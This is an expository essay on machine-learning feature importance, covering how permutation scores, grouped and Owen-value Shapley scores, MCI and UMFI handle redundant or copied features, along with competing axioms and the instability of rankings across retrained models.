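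Joint shuffling also avoids giving nonzero scores to features that should have none. Ewald and colleagues give an example where X2 is an exact copy of X1, the outcome Y is independent of both, and the model is x1 − x2. The prediction is zero on every real row, yet shuffling X1 alone raises the loss from 1 to 3. Shuffling both columns together leaves them equal in every row, so they still cancel and the score is zero.

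Other grouped scores handle cancellation similarly. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) measures a group's importance in models that sum one curve per feature, using the average absolute size of the group's combined contribution. In a simulation with two features that carry conflicting signals, the group's importance fell to zero as their correlation approached 1. Each feature's contribution could still be large, but the two increasingly cancelled out, so together they had less effect on any prediction.

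Shapley values can also be computed for groups. Group Shapley treats each group as a single player whose features all join at once. A group that contains X1 and X2 gets (w1 + w2)x at α = 1, however the model divides the weight between them. In the example with Z and W, the group {Z, Q} gets ½ and W gets ½, which is the right split if Q is only a copy.

This credits the group but not its members. The Owen value, which *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025) traces to a 1977 paper by Owen, credits both. *Shapley Sets* (2023) describes it as a two-step procedure. A game among the groups first gives each group a Shapley value, and a game within each group then divides that value among its members. With conditional payoffs, Z and Q get ¼ each and W keeps ½. If a group consists only of exact copies, their scores are equal and add up to the merged feature's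 score, regardless of how many copies there are.

Another way to compute the Owen value is to average over only the orders in which each group's members join consecutively. Kumar and colleagues discuss a similar proposal by Frye and colleagues, which counts only the orders in which causes join before their effects. Q gets zero under this proposal if it is known to be an effect of Z. Kumar and colleagues say that the other features also return to the values they had without the copy, but this isn't true if all the permitted orders have equal weight. Z comes before Q in three orders, and W comes after Z in two of them, so W still gets 2/3. If Z and Q had to join consecutively, as they do for the Owen value, W would come after Z in only half the orders and get 1/2, as it did without the copy.

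*Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023) defines both marginal and conditional Owen values. The choice between them still affects how credit is divided within a group. In the linear model, marginal Owen values give the group a total of (w1 + w2)x but split it into w1x and w2x, so the features get unequal credit whenever the weights differ. To get equal shares, the analyst needs conditional payoffs within the group or a rule that divides the total equally.

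### Where do the groups come from?

Exact copies are easy to group, but real features are usually correlated to varying degrees. Some researchers group them by what they measure. *Feature redundancy, redshift, and class-prior effects in SDSS--WISE photometric classification* (2026) does this for a model that classifies astronomical objects, with separate groups for redshift (how far an object's light has shifted towards longer wavelengths), size, colours and surface brightness. The three size features scored 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.0005 when shuffled one at a time, a total of 0.0007. Shuffling them together gave a score of 0.0021, three times that total.

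That was still negligible beside redshift's score of 0.5312. In a second model without redshift, the joint score of the size features was 0.1422, about 68 times higher. Pooling had stopped the size features from masking one another, but redshift, which belonged to another group, could still mask them. The study also found that its engineered size features did not measurably improve accuracy once the colours were available. It therefore interprets 0.1422 as how much the model relies on size, not how much those features add. A joint shuffle measures reliance on a group as an ordinary shuffle measures reliance on one feature, and it can still create combinations of size and colour that never occur.

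*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) compares joint shuffling with refitting the model without the group, and finds that the results can differ greatly. It suggests shuffling when the groups are almost uncorrelated with one another, because shuffling takes less computation. For correlated groups an analyst can refit, but two groups that carry the same information will then both score near zero, as two copies of a feature do under LOCO.

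Other researchers group features by their correlations, as the scikit-learn tutorial does, and have to choose a threshold. *Auditing automated research assessment* (2026) starts with features that theory suggests should be related, then applies a correlation threshold of 0.6. It shuffles each block as one feature throughout its selection procedure. *Using Machine Learning to Find Ghostly Damped Lyα Systems in SDSS DR14* (2020), a study of gas clouds in front of quasars, groups 30 features into 10 clusters and keeps one from each. Its threshold is 0.85, partly because two features of particular interest then form their own cluster and can be compared with the rest. That reason is sensible, but it makes the groups, and so the scores, depend partly on which comparison the researchers wanted to make.

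A small change in the threshold can greatly change the scores and the ranking. Suppose α is 0.6 in the running example. If the threshold is just above 0.6, the analyst reports two features with permutation scores of 2 each. If it is just below, the analyst reports one group with a score of 6.4. An unrelated feature with a score of 3 would rank first when the two features are reported separately and second when they are grouped.

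Correlation also doesn't divide features neatly into groups. If X2 has a correlation of 0.7 with both X1 and X3, the correlation between X1 and X3 can be as low as −0.02. In that case, with a threshold of 0.6, a rule that joins any linked features would put all three in one group, even though X1 and X3 are almost uncorrelated. A rule that requires every pair in a group to be correlated would have to separate X2 from either X1 or X3, and some of the shared credit would again depend on how features in different groups compete.

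Even a correct list of copies may not be enough to decide how to group the features. In the data market, a group of all three identical features would get the whole payment, and dividing it equally among them would still give A, who sells two of them, two thirds. Grouping the features by seller would give A and B half each, whether or not A copied hers. But that requires knowing who owns each feature, which can't be inferred from the correlations.

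## Should redundancy collapse be required at all?

Whether redundancy collapse is a reasonable requirement depends on what people want from an importance score. Some researchers want a copied feature to keep all its importance, while others want any feature that adds nothing to the rest to score zero. An auditor may want two exact copies to score differently.

### Full credit for every copy

*Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (Janssen, Guan and Robeva, 2023) proposes three axioms for scores that scientists use to learn about data. One of them has two parts. The first, invariance under redundant information, requires that adding a function of features already in the table not change the importance of any of them. The second, symmetry under duplication, requires that a feature and a one-to-one re-encoding of it, such as Celsius and Fahrenheit, have equal importance.

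They argue that duplicating a feature doesn't change how the data relate to the outcome. How a random forest or a lasso divides credit between the copies is a property of the fitted model only. A copy also adds no new interactions, so the other features should keep their scores too. Shapley values violate this when Y = ZW + ε, where adding a copy of Z raised W's value from 1/2 to 2/3. Janssen and colleagues require equal scores for copies so that a method can't dismiss a feature that may be part of the true causal mechanism just because prediction doesn't need it.

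For exact copies, the first part of this axiom is the same as the drop-and-compare reading of redundancy collapse, even though the axiom looks like the opposite. The table before duplication is the merged table, so deleting the copy's score must leave the merged table's scores. The axiom therefore agrees with the formal statement by Sengupta and colleagues. It conflicts with the vanishing reading unless the merged feature also scores zero.

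Catav and colleagues proposed a score of this kind in 2021, called marginal contribution feature importance (MCI). Let v(S) be the reduction in loss that the best possible model achieves with the features in S, compared with the best constant guess. As Janssen and colleagues describe it, a feature's MCI score is the largest gain it brings to any set of other features:

MCI(X_i) = max over S of [v(S ∪ {X_i}) − v(S)].

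In the running example, X1 adds (1 + α)² when it is the only feature and 1 − α² when X2 is already included. Its score is the larger gain, which is (1 + α)² for any α between 0 and 1. This score rises from 1 for unrelated features to 4 for exact copies, and the merged feature also scores 4. Equality and drop-and-compare hold, but vanishing fails, and so does sum-and-compare, because the two copies' scores add up to 8. Adding a copy doesn't lower a feature's score because the maximum gain comes from a set without the copy.

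Calculating MCI exactly requires considering every set of features. Janssen and colleagues introduce ultra-marginal feature importance (UMFI), which replaces this search with two steps.

1. Transform the features into a set S that is independent of X_i but that, together with X_i, preserves all the information about the outcome.
2. Report v(S ∪ {X_i}) − v(S).

For X1 in the running example, the first step replaces X2 with X2 − αX1. This remainder explains a variance of 1 − α² on its own and 2 + 2α together with X1. The difference is again (1 + α)².

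MCI and UMFI give different results when correlated features interact. In one simulation, x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.5, as do x3 and x4, and the outcome is the sum of all four features plus the sign of x1x2. The extra term should make x1 and x2 more important than x3 and x4. MCI barely reflects this, because x1 contributes most when added to sets that exclude x2, and without x2 it predicts little of the extra term. The ideal scores for x1 and x3 are 4.55 and 4.50 under MCI, and 5.29 and 4.50 under UMFI. The estimated scores showed the same pattern, with MCI giving all four features about the same importance and UMFI ranking x1 and x2 clearly higher.

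Janssen and colleagues tested redundancy with the outcome y = x1 + x2, where x3 was x1 plus a little noise and x4 was unrelated to the other variables. They used 1,000 rows, estimated v with random forests, and repeated the simulation 100 times. UMFI with linear regression gave x1 and x2 about equal importance, as the axiom requires. MCI and a version of UMFI that removes dependence more flexibly scored x2 slightly higher than x1. With ideal models, MCI and UMFI would both give x1 and x2 a score of 1 and the near-copy x3 at least 0.99. Permutation importance under the true function would give x3 a score of zero.

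MCI also gave some importance to x4, whose ideal score is zero, because the method takes the largest of eight noisy estimates, which is usually positive. The same bias would explain a result on breast-cancer data with 50 genes, 40 of which Janssen and colleagues had shuffled to destroy any link with the disease. MCI gave every shuffled gene a positive median score. UMFI with linear regression gave 97.5 per cent of them zero, though its scores varied more from run to run. It also handled about 4,000 features in an hour, while exact MCI handled 19.

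Invariance also covers kinds of redundancy other than copies, and both methods can fail on these. Let A and B be independent fair coin flips and let the outcome be A. B is useless and its MCI score is zero. Now add a column C that records whether A and B differ. C is redundant because it is a function of A and B. But given C, B determines A, so B's MCI score rises from zero to the highest possible value.

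UMFI has a different problem with the same table. To score B, the analyst could use either A or C as the transformed set. Each is independent of B and determines the outcome once B is known, so both meet the conditions that Janssen and colleagues set. But B scores zero if the analyst picks A and the maximum if she picks C. Their proof that UMFI satisfies the axiom for any distribution uses the same transformation before and after the redundant feature is added, but the definition does not specify which one to choose. For jointly normal data, linear regression determines which transformation to use.

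Full credit also makes a list of scores harder to use. Ten copies of temperature would take the top ten places, and an analyst who kept the top ten features would have only one useful quantity. The scores are not shares of a total, so their sum is meaningless. These problems hardly matter to a scientist who wants to know which measurements are related to a disease, but they make the scores a poor basis for choosing features or dividing a payment.

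### No credit without new information

Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose what they call a minimal axiom: a feature's importance is zero if and only if the feature is independent of the outcome given all the other features. The axiom does not specify how large the nonzero scores should be. They chose this criterion because statisticians already have tests for conditional independence with known error rates, whereas ranking features and keeping the top few does not control false discoveries.

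Verdinelli and Wasserman proposed a stricter requirement, that correlation must not affect importance at all. Making a feature independent of the others must not change its score, provided that its own distribution, the joint distribution of the others, and the rule that produces the outcome stay the same. Permutation importance meets this requirement when the outcome is a sum of one term per feature, which is why X1 scores 2 for every α in the running example. It can fail the requirement otherwise. If the outcome is X1X2 plus noise, for example, X1 scores 2 + 2α², which depends on α.

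Reyero Lobo and colleagues decline to make this a universal rule, because whether a drop in importance is a distortion depends on the purpose. Importance needs to be reduced for overlap when the goal is to measure what a feature adds to the others, as in their house-price example, but not when the goal is to list useful predictors. The same reasoning counts against making redundancy collapse universal, since its vanishing reading assumes one of these purposes and its drop-and-compare reading assumes the other.

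The minimal axiom conflicts with another axiom of Janssen and colleagues, the blood relation axiom, which requires a positive score exactly when a causal path runs between a feature and the outcome or the two share a common ancestor. Under the usual assumptions, this means the score must be positive whenever the two are statistically associated.

Suppose the outcome is X0 plus noise, and X1 has a correlation of 0.6 with X0. Conditional Shapley values give X1 a score of 0.18, although X1 adds no information about the outcome once X0 is known. Reyero Lobo and colleagues use such a case to criticise the method, and call the positive score a false discovery. Under the blood relation axiom, a positive score is correct, and UMFI gives X1 0.36. Janssen and colleagues draw on Grömping's argument that one can't tell from observational data whether X1 causes X0, which then causes the outcome, or X0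 causes both X1 and the outcome. A score of zero for X1 might therefore lead an analyst to dismiss the root cause.

The requirements are reversed in the example from Wilming and colleagues, where x2 is the noise in x1. The minimal axiom requires a positive score for x2, because x2 helps recover the label from x1. The blood relation axiom requires zero, because the noise has no connection with the label. UMFI gives zero, since removing x2's influence from x1 leaves the label. Each axiom therefore rules out a score that the other requires, and no neutral, data-based notion of importance could settle what score redundant features should get.

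Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that permutation importance satisfies the minimal axiom for the best possible model, assuming additive noise. Such a model's predictions don't depend on a feature that adds nothing to the others, so shuffling that feature has no effect. Conditional Shapley values fail the axiom, but global Shapley values with marginal resampling satisfy it. These results contradict the common view that shuffling can detect only whether a feature is related to the outcome on its own.

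The result does little to defend permutation importance against the objections about copies. Reyero Lobo and colleagues exclude exact copies by assumption. Near-copies each add a little information, so their scores must be positive, but a score could be 2 or 0.002. Applied to exact copies, the axiom would require both to score zero, as they do under LOCO. The axiom works best when only one feature is redundant given the other, as with X0 and X1, because the feature with the unique information keeps its credit.

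Trained models may also fall short of the ideal model. Hooker and Mentch's random forests gave importance to a correlated feature that had no effect on the outcome. Reyero Lobo and colleagues know of no fully valid significance test for permutation importance, and a simple t-test produces too many false positives when features are highly correlated.

### What a model reads and what its predictions reveal

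The strongest objection to treating copies alike is that a model may use only one of them. Suppose the Celsius sensor in the weather table breaks and reports 0 on a day when the temperature is −10 °C, or 14 °F. The formula 660 − 5F still predicts a demand of 590, but 500 − 9C now predicts 500. The formula 340 − 18C + 5F predicts 410, an error twice as large. The permutation scores of the Celsius column in these formulas were 0, 100 and 400 per cent, which are proportional to the squared errors. An engineer who has to decide which sensor needs a backup would want these scores.

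Two columns carry the same information only while the link between them holds. Marginal resampling breaks that link and measures the effect on the model. The rows it creates may be impossible under normal conditions, yet a faulty sensor, a data-entry error or a change in the population can produce them. Requiring redundancy collapse means assuming that none of these will occur.

The equality reading, which requires exact copies to score equally, also conflicts with the requirement that a feature score zero if the model doesn't use it. The zero-score requirement is natural for the bank customer in the example from Chen and colleagues. In the model 2x1, where x2 is an exact copy of x1, x2 must score zero. Equal scoring would then force x1 to score zero too, even though it is the only feature the model uses. An auditor who wants to know which features a formula uses therefore has to give up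 the equality reading.

The case is less clear when the ignored feature is a protected attribute. Suppose a lender's model is 2H, where H is the length of an applicant's credit history, and the data also include the applicant's age, which the model ignores. Both features are standard normal, with a correlation of 0.9. The next table shows four global scores, assuming the outcome is the model's prediction plus independent noise.

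| Score | Credit history | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 8 | 0 |
| Conditional resampling | 1.52 | 0 |
| Shapley value with conditional payoffs | 2.38 | 1.62 |
| Variance of the prediction that the feature explains alone | 4 | 3.24 |

Age has a permutation score of zero, although it explains 81 per cent of the variance in the predictions. The zero correctly shows that the formula doesn't use age, but the model could still treat young and old applicants differently. If age and H were exact copies, the lender could change the formula from twice age to twice H without changing any applicant's decision, yet the score for age would drop from 8 to 0.

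The Shapley value of 1.62 reflects the connection, but a reader may wrongly conclude from it that the model uses age. An auditor concerned about unequal outcomes could compare the predictions for younger and older applicants without any attribution method, and one who wants to enforce a ban on using age needs a score that is zero for ignored features, so redundancy collapse would not help either of them much.

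Reyero Lobo and colleagues avoid the dispute by treating the fitted model only as an estimate of the relationship in the data. That suits a biologist studying genes, but a bank's customers are subject to the bank's particular formula, whether or not it estimates that relationship well.

### Rankings that change when a model is retrained

Some of the trouble with redundant features may be unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) defines three properties that someone might want from a feature ranking.

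- A ranking is faithful to a model if feature j ranks above feature k whenever j has the higher score in that model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if, for every pair, one feature ranks above the other.

Their main theorem assumes that for every pair of features j and k in a correlated group, j scores higher in one model and k scores higher in another. They call this the Rashomon property. Under this assumption, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because a complete ranking must rank one of the two features above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is stable, it also puts j above k for the model in which k scores higher, so it is not faithful to that model.

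The theorem is correct, but it doesn't need completeness. Faithfulness to the first model requires ranking j above k, and faithfulness to the second requires the reverse, so no stable ranking can be faithful to both, even if it is incomplete. Tying the two features doesn't resolve the conflict, because the stated definition requires a faithful ranking to put the higher-scoring feature first. This undermines the paper's claim that an analyst can have any two of the three properties. The claim holds if "faithful" means only that the ranking never reverses the model's order, which permits ties. Caraker and colleagues use this weaker sense when they measure unfaithfulness.

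The Rashomon property also does not require the models to predict well. In the running example, the models 2x1 and 2x2 rank the features in opposite orders at any correlation. But unless the features are nearly identical, both models predict much worse than x1 + x2, so nobody would use them.

Caraker and colleagues give a further theorem to show that the Rashomon property is inevitable for ordinary training methods, and they list a correlation of zero as one of the few exceptions. Their proof assumes that the two features play identical roles in the data. The order of such features depends on chance even when they are independent, because sampling noise determines which one gets the larger fitted weight. When the roles differ, even a strong correlation may not make the order unstable. In the paper's own experiment with data from the lender Lending Club, age and length of credit history had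 a correlation of 0.86, but age had three times the importance, and no correlated pair had an unstable order.

Changes of order were common in the experiments. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted-tree models on a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features, each with a different random seed and test set. Two measures of tumour size, with a correlation of 0.98, swapped places in 48 per cent of comparisons between models. A pair of features counted as unstable if its order changed in more than 10 per cent of comparisons. In the experiment that compared methods, 41 per cent of all pairs were unstable under SHAP and 91 per cent under permutation importance.

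Correlation can't account for all of that difference. In the paper's grouping, about 301 of the 435 pairs consist of features from the same correlated group, but 396 pairs were unstable under permutation importance, so at least 95 of the unstable pairs must involve features from different groups. Many permutation scores may have been too close to zero for their order to be meaningful, as in the scikit-learn tutorial.

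In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68 per cent had at least one unstable pair among their correlated features. The figure was 35 per cent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 per cent for the rest. A dataset with more features has more pairs, so there are more chances to find an unstable one even if the important features keep their order. The survey is good evidence that analysts should check for instability, but it doesn't show that 68 per cent of published rankings are unreliable.

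The proposed remedy, DASH, trains many models and averages each feature's SHAP scores across them. Features with identical roles then have the same expected score, so the average moves towards the equality reading, though this can be slow. For the two tumour measures, averages over 25 models still disagreed about the order 30 per cent of the time. The paper reports no disagreement at 50 models, but only 50 had been trained, so if each average used distinct models, only one average existed and no disagreement was possible. By the paper's formula, an average over 50 new models would put the pair in the wrong order about 14 per cent of the time.

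Equal scores can still be the wrong size. Suppose many analysts each fit a least-squares model to 1,000 rows of the running example at α = 0.999. The average permutation score of each feature is about 3, although both score 2 under the true function, because uneven weights raise one score by more than they lower the other. Reyero Lobo and colleagues cite a result that it is generally better to average the models' predictions before computing importance. In this example, that would bring both scores close to 2. The merged feature would still score 8, so averaging would not satisfy drop-and-compare.

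Training with new seeds also misses one source of error, the choice of training data. A least-squares fit to the same rows returns the same weights every time, however uneven they are. Caraker and colleagues found that all 50 of their boosted-tree models ranked the features identically when they switched off the random sampling of rows and columns. A method can look perfectly stable in such a test and still rank the features differently on next month's data.

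They extend their theorem to conditional SHAP values when two features have equal effects and symmetric causal positions. Their experiments use a software mode that, as they acknowledge, doesn't compute these values exactly, so the evidence on this point is weak. The results are also inconsistent. For a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the two effects, the order flips 48 per cent of the time in one table and never in another.

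Even if the theorem applies, a change of order matters less when the scores are almost equal. Suppose retraining turns the earlier model of two near-copies, 11x1 − 9x2, into 11x2 − 9x1. The conditional Shapley values may swap order, but each changes only slightly, whereas the marginal value of x1 falls from 11 to −9 and that of x2 rises from −9 to 11. In a theorem about rankings, both count as reversals, but an analyst who looks at the scores can see that the first is harmless.

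Caraker and colleagues also apply their theorem to fairness audits, claiming that a single-model audit is a coin flip when a protected proxy and another feature are collinear and similar in importance. That is true if the features are equally important. But at the usual 5 per cent level, their condition for "similar" allows an average gap of 1.6 standard deviations. With that gap and normally distributed scores, a single model would rank the more important feature first about 95 per cent of the time.

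Their simulation of loan refusals gives a stronger reason for concern. It used 10,000 applications, 25 models and five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. Among 6,602 refused applicants, 43 per cent would have received a different main reason depending on which model the lender used. Most could do little with knowing that their bonus mattered slightly more than their salary. A lender that reported income as a single reason would avoid many of these changes, without having to decide how much importance to assign to each kind of income.
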